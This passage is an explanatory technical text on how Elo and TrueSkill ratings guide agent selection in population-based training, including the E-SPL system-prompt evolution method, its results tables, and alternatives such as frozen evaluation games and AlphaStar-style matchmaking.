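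Both teams measured the final results separately from the training games. The Capture the Flag team held a tournament on new maps for trained agents, simpler versions of the agent, scripted bots and human players. The trained agents won more often than the humans. In another test, two professional game testers won only 25 per cent of games against a fixed pair of agents after practising against them for twelve hours.

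Liu and colleagues used Nash averaging to choose three evaluation teams from ten that they had trained in other ways. Elo alone would have been misleading, because it rated team B 68 points above team A although B won only 40 per cent of the games between them. The main agents' results also depended on the evaluation pool. The version with the highest Elo in a tournament among the trained populations had more mixed results against the three separate teams.

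### Copying the wrong agent

A rule that copies agents with high ratings will sometimes copy the wrong one, because ratings partly reflect luck and lag behind changes in skill. The 47 per cent threshold corresponds to a gap of 21 Elo points. The table applies this threshold to one-on-one games, using the formulas for noise and lag from the section on changing skill.

| K | Chance that a check overwrites the better of two agents, if it is 20 points stronger | Games before a sudden improvement protects an agent |
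|---|---|---|
| 32 | 29% | 12 |
| 4 | 6% | 94 |
| 0.1 | almost none | 3,700 |

In the last column, an agent starts 100 points below its rival and suddenly becomes 100 points stronger than the rival. Until its rating catches up, a check would replace it with a copy of the weaker agent and destroy what it had just learned. A small K reduces the effect of lucky results but makes this mistake more likely.

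Liu and colleagues chose a K of 0.1 because football results depend so much on chance. In a two-a-side game, an agent's rating makes up only half of its team's average, so errors in the rating take twice as long to correct, and at this K the rating lags the agent's skill by roughly 14,000 matches. The lag may not have mattered much, because 400 million frames are enough for about 440,000 full-length matches if the agent learns from each frame once. But the agents reused stored frames, so they played fewer matches than that.

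The published algorithm also introduces error by copying the network but not the rating. The copy plays as well as its parent, but its rating starts at least 21 points lower, and closing even half of that gap takes about 9,600 matches. Until then, the program may needlessly replace the copy again. If the copy inherited the rating too, it would start with about the right rating but would also inherit any error that luck had caused in its parent's rating.

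A wrong choice also affects the other agents. As copies spread, all agents play more of their training and rated games against the same style, which distorts the ratings as described for near-copies. In a pool of rock, paper and scissors players, a few lucky wins could lead the program to make many copies of a rock player. Paper players would then win more, and the program would start copying them instead. It could keep cycling through the three styles, with the ratings appearing to justify each change.

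### Rating prompts while the model learns

*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) introduces E-SPL, a method that trains a language model on problems while also improving its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each problem. E-SPL treats each prompt as a player and uses TrueSkill ratings to select among them. Each prompt stays the same while the model that runs it changes during training.

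In each E-SPL training step, the model makes five attempts at each of ten problems under each of three prompts, or 150 attempts in all. E-SPL ranks the prompts by their success rates and updates their ratings as if they had played a three-player game. The same attempts are used to train the model's weights, so the ratings require no extra test games.

A fixed copy of the model then edits the best of the three prompts, based on the attempts made with it. The new version starts with the old one's μ and a variance σ² that is larger by 1. In one step out of five, on average, E-SPL also creates a prompt that combines ideas from all three.

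E-SPL uses the Xbox defaults for TrueSkill, including a drift of 0.083. To choose prompts for the next step, it adds 2σ to μ, whereas the Xbox leaderboards subtract 3σ, so prompts with uncertain ratings are tried more often. In the simple version that the researchers found effective, each step uses the prompt with the highest μ + 2σ and two others picked at random from the ten newest.

These are the success rates in per cent. In the first three tests, DeepSeek-v3.1 works on mathematics problems, and in the last, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answers questions with a search tool.

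| Test | Training the weights only | Improving the prompt only | Both (E-SPL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 56.3 | 57.3 | 60.6 |
| HMMT 2025 | 50.0 | 48.6 | 52.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 38.8 | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Search questions | 44.2 | 34.0 | 48.6 |

In the first column, the model made a third as many attempts per problem as in E-SPL. With the same number of attempts, it reached 50.5 per cent on HMMT and 39.2 per cent on BeyondAIME, still below E-SPL. The BeyondAIME result is the most convincing, because three E-SPL runs averaged 44.8 per cent with a standard deviation of only 0.4. Most of the other figures come from single runs, and AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a gain of 4.3 points there amounts to little more than one extra problem solved.

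E-SPL took about 20 per cent longer per training step, mainly because training waited for the prompt edits. The results are good evidence for the whole method but don't show how much the ratings contributed. Zhang and colleagues report that the ratings predicted the prompts' relative performance on the test problems. But they didn't compare TrueSkill with a simpler rule, such as always keeping the latest winner.

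### What an old rating means after the weights change

An E-SPL rating describes how a prompt performed with the weights the model had at the time. Comparisons within a training step are fair because all three prompts use the same weights and problems. If training then improves the model equally under every prompt, the ranking stays correct.

But training can also change which prompt is best. A prompt that tells the model to check small cases may help early on but become useless once the model does this without being told. Its rating would still reflect the earlier advantage. A prompt can also become more useful with training. E-SPL selects highly rated prompts more often, so the model gets more practice with them, which may improve their results and raise their ratings further.

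TrueSkill's drift does little to account for this, because it depends on the number of comparisons and not on how much the model has trained. E-SPL tests three prompts per step and creates about 1.2 new ones, so the average prompt is compared only 2.5 times before ten newer ones replace it. Over those comparisons, drift adds about 0.13 units of uncertainty, or 6 Elo points.

Keeping only the ten newest prompts gives much better protection. Zhang and colleagues introduced this limit to avoid stale prompts, and it removes a typical prompt after about eight training steps. But it may discard a prompt that is still the best, although edited versions of that prompt may survive.

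With so few comparisons, luck matters too. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts, so the difference between two prompts has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. In the noisiest case, a prompt that is truly 3 points better than a rival would beat it only about 62 per cent of the time. The winner's new rating includes some of this luck, and so does the rating its edited version inherits.

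The rule for combined prompts has a clearer flaw. It averages the parents' ratings as if they were independent measurements of the new prompt's skill. If all three parents have σ = 3, the new prompt starts with σ = 1.7, so its rating appears more certain than any parent's although nobody has tested it. The smaller σ makes E-SPL less likely to test it. This may be one reason combining prompts had no clear benefit, with a gain of 1.1 points on HMMT and a loss of 0.6 on BeyondAIME.

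Running some old prompts again with the current weights would be a direct check. With five attempts at each of the same ten problems, each old prompt would add 50 attempts to the 150 in a normal step. Adding drift after every change to the weights, as Glicko does after every rating period, would also help.

### Alternatives and what they cost

The safest alternative is to freeze the agents and play separate evaluation games before replacing any of them. Every agent can then face the same opponents, and the matchmaker doesn't affect the result. But these games use computation that could have gone into training. For two agents rated against known opponents of similar strength, estimating the difference in their ratings with a 95 per cent interval of ±50 points takes about 370 games each. A population of 32 would need almost 12,000 games per round.

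Testing only the agent about to be replaced and its proposed parent takes fewer games than testing every agent. If the two play 400 games against each other, the interval for their rating difference is about ±34 points. These games can't show whether the agent beats the parent but loses to everyone else, so some of the games should be against other opponents. The final rating needs new games that weren't used to decide which agents survive, as it does when picking the best of 16 versions.

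A program can choose training opponents by measured win rates instead of ratings. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league that included many frozen earlier versions. The learner's win rate against each one helped decide how often they met. One rule gives each opponent a weight of (1 − p)², where *p* is the learner's chance of beating it. An opponent the learner beats 10 per cent of the time then appears 81 times as often as one it beats 90 per cent of the time. A weight of p(1 − p) favours even games instead.

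Measured win rates can reveal an opponent that has a low rating but beats this particular learner, as the attacker beat KataGo. Matchmaking by rating might never pair the two. But estimating win rates takes many games. With 32 learners and 100 frozen opponents, playing 50 games for each of the 3,200 pairs would take 160,000 games. Even then, a win rate near one half would have a standard error of 7 percentage points, and the estimate would go out of date as the learner changed. The weight (1 − p)² can also give a beginner too many opponents it has no chance of beating.

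For replacements, a program can use the stopping rule that Rowland and colleagues describe and wait until the agent's confidence interval no longer overlaps the parent's. For 95 per cent intervals and games against known opponents of similar strength, the typical number of games is:

| True gap | Games per agent |
|---|---|
| 200 points | 46 |
| 100 points | 185 |
| 50 points | 741 |
| 20 points | 4,630 |

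The agents have to stay frozen during these games. Checking for separation after every game also makes a false result from luck more likely, so it is better to schedule a few checks in advance. If two agents never separate, the program can keep both, which slows selection but keeps variety in the pool.

Choosing which agent to test and choosing which to delete need different rules. E-SPL's μ + 2σ is sensible for testing, because a bad choice wastes only one comparison. Deleting an agent can permanently lose a strategy, so it should require stronger evidence. Saving a copy of every agent before overwriting it takes only storage and makes a wrong decision reversible.
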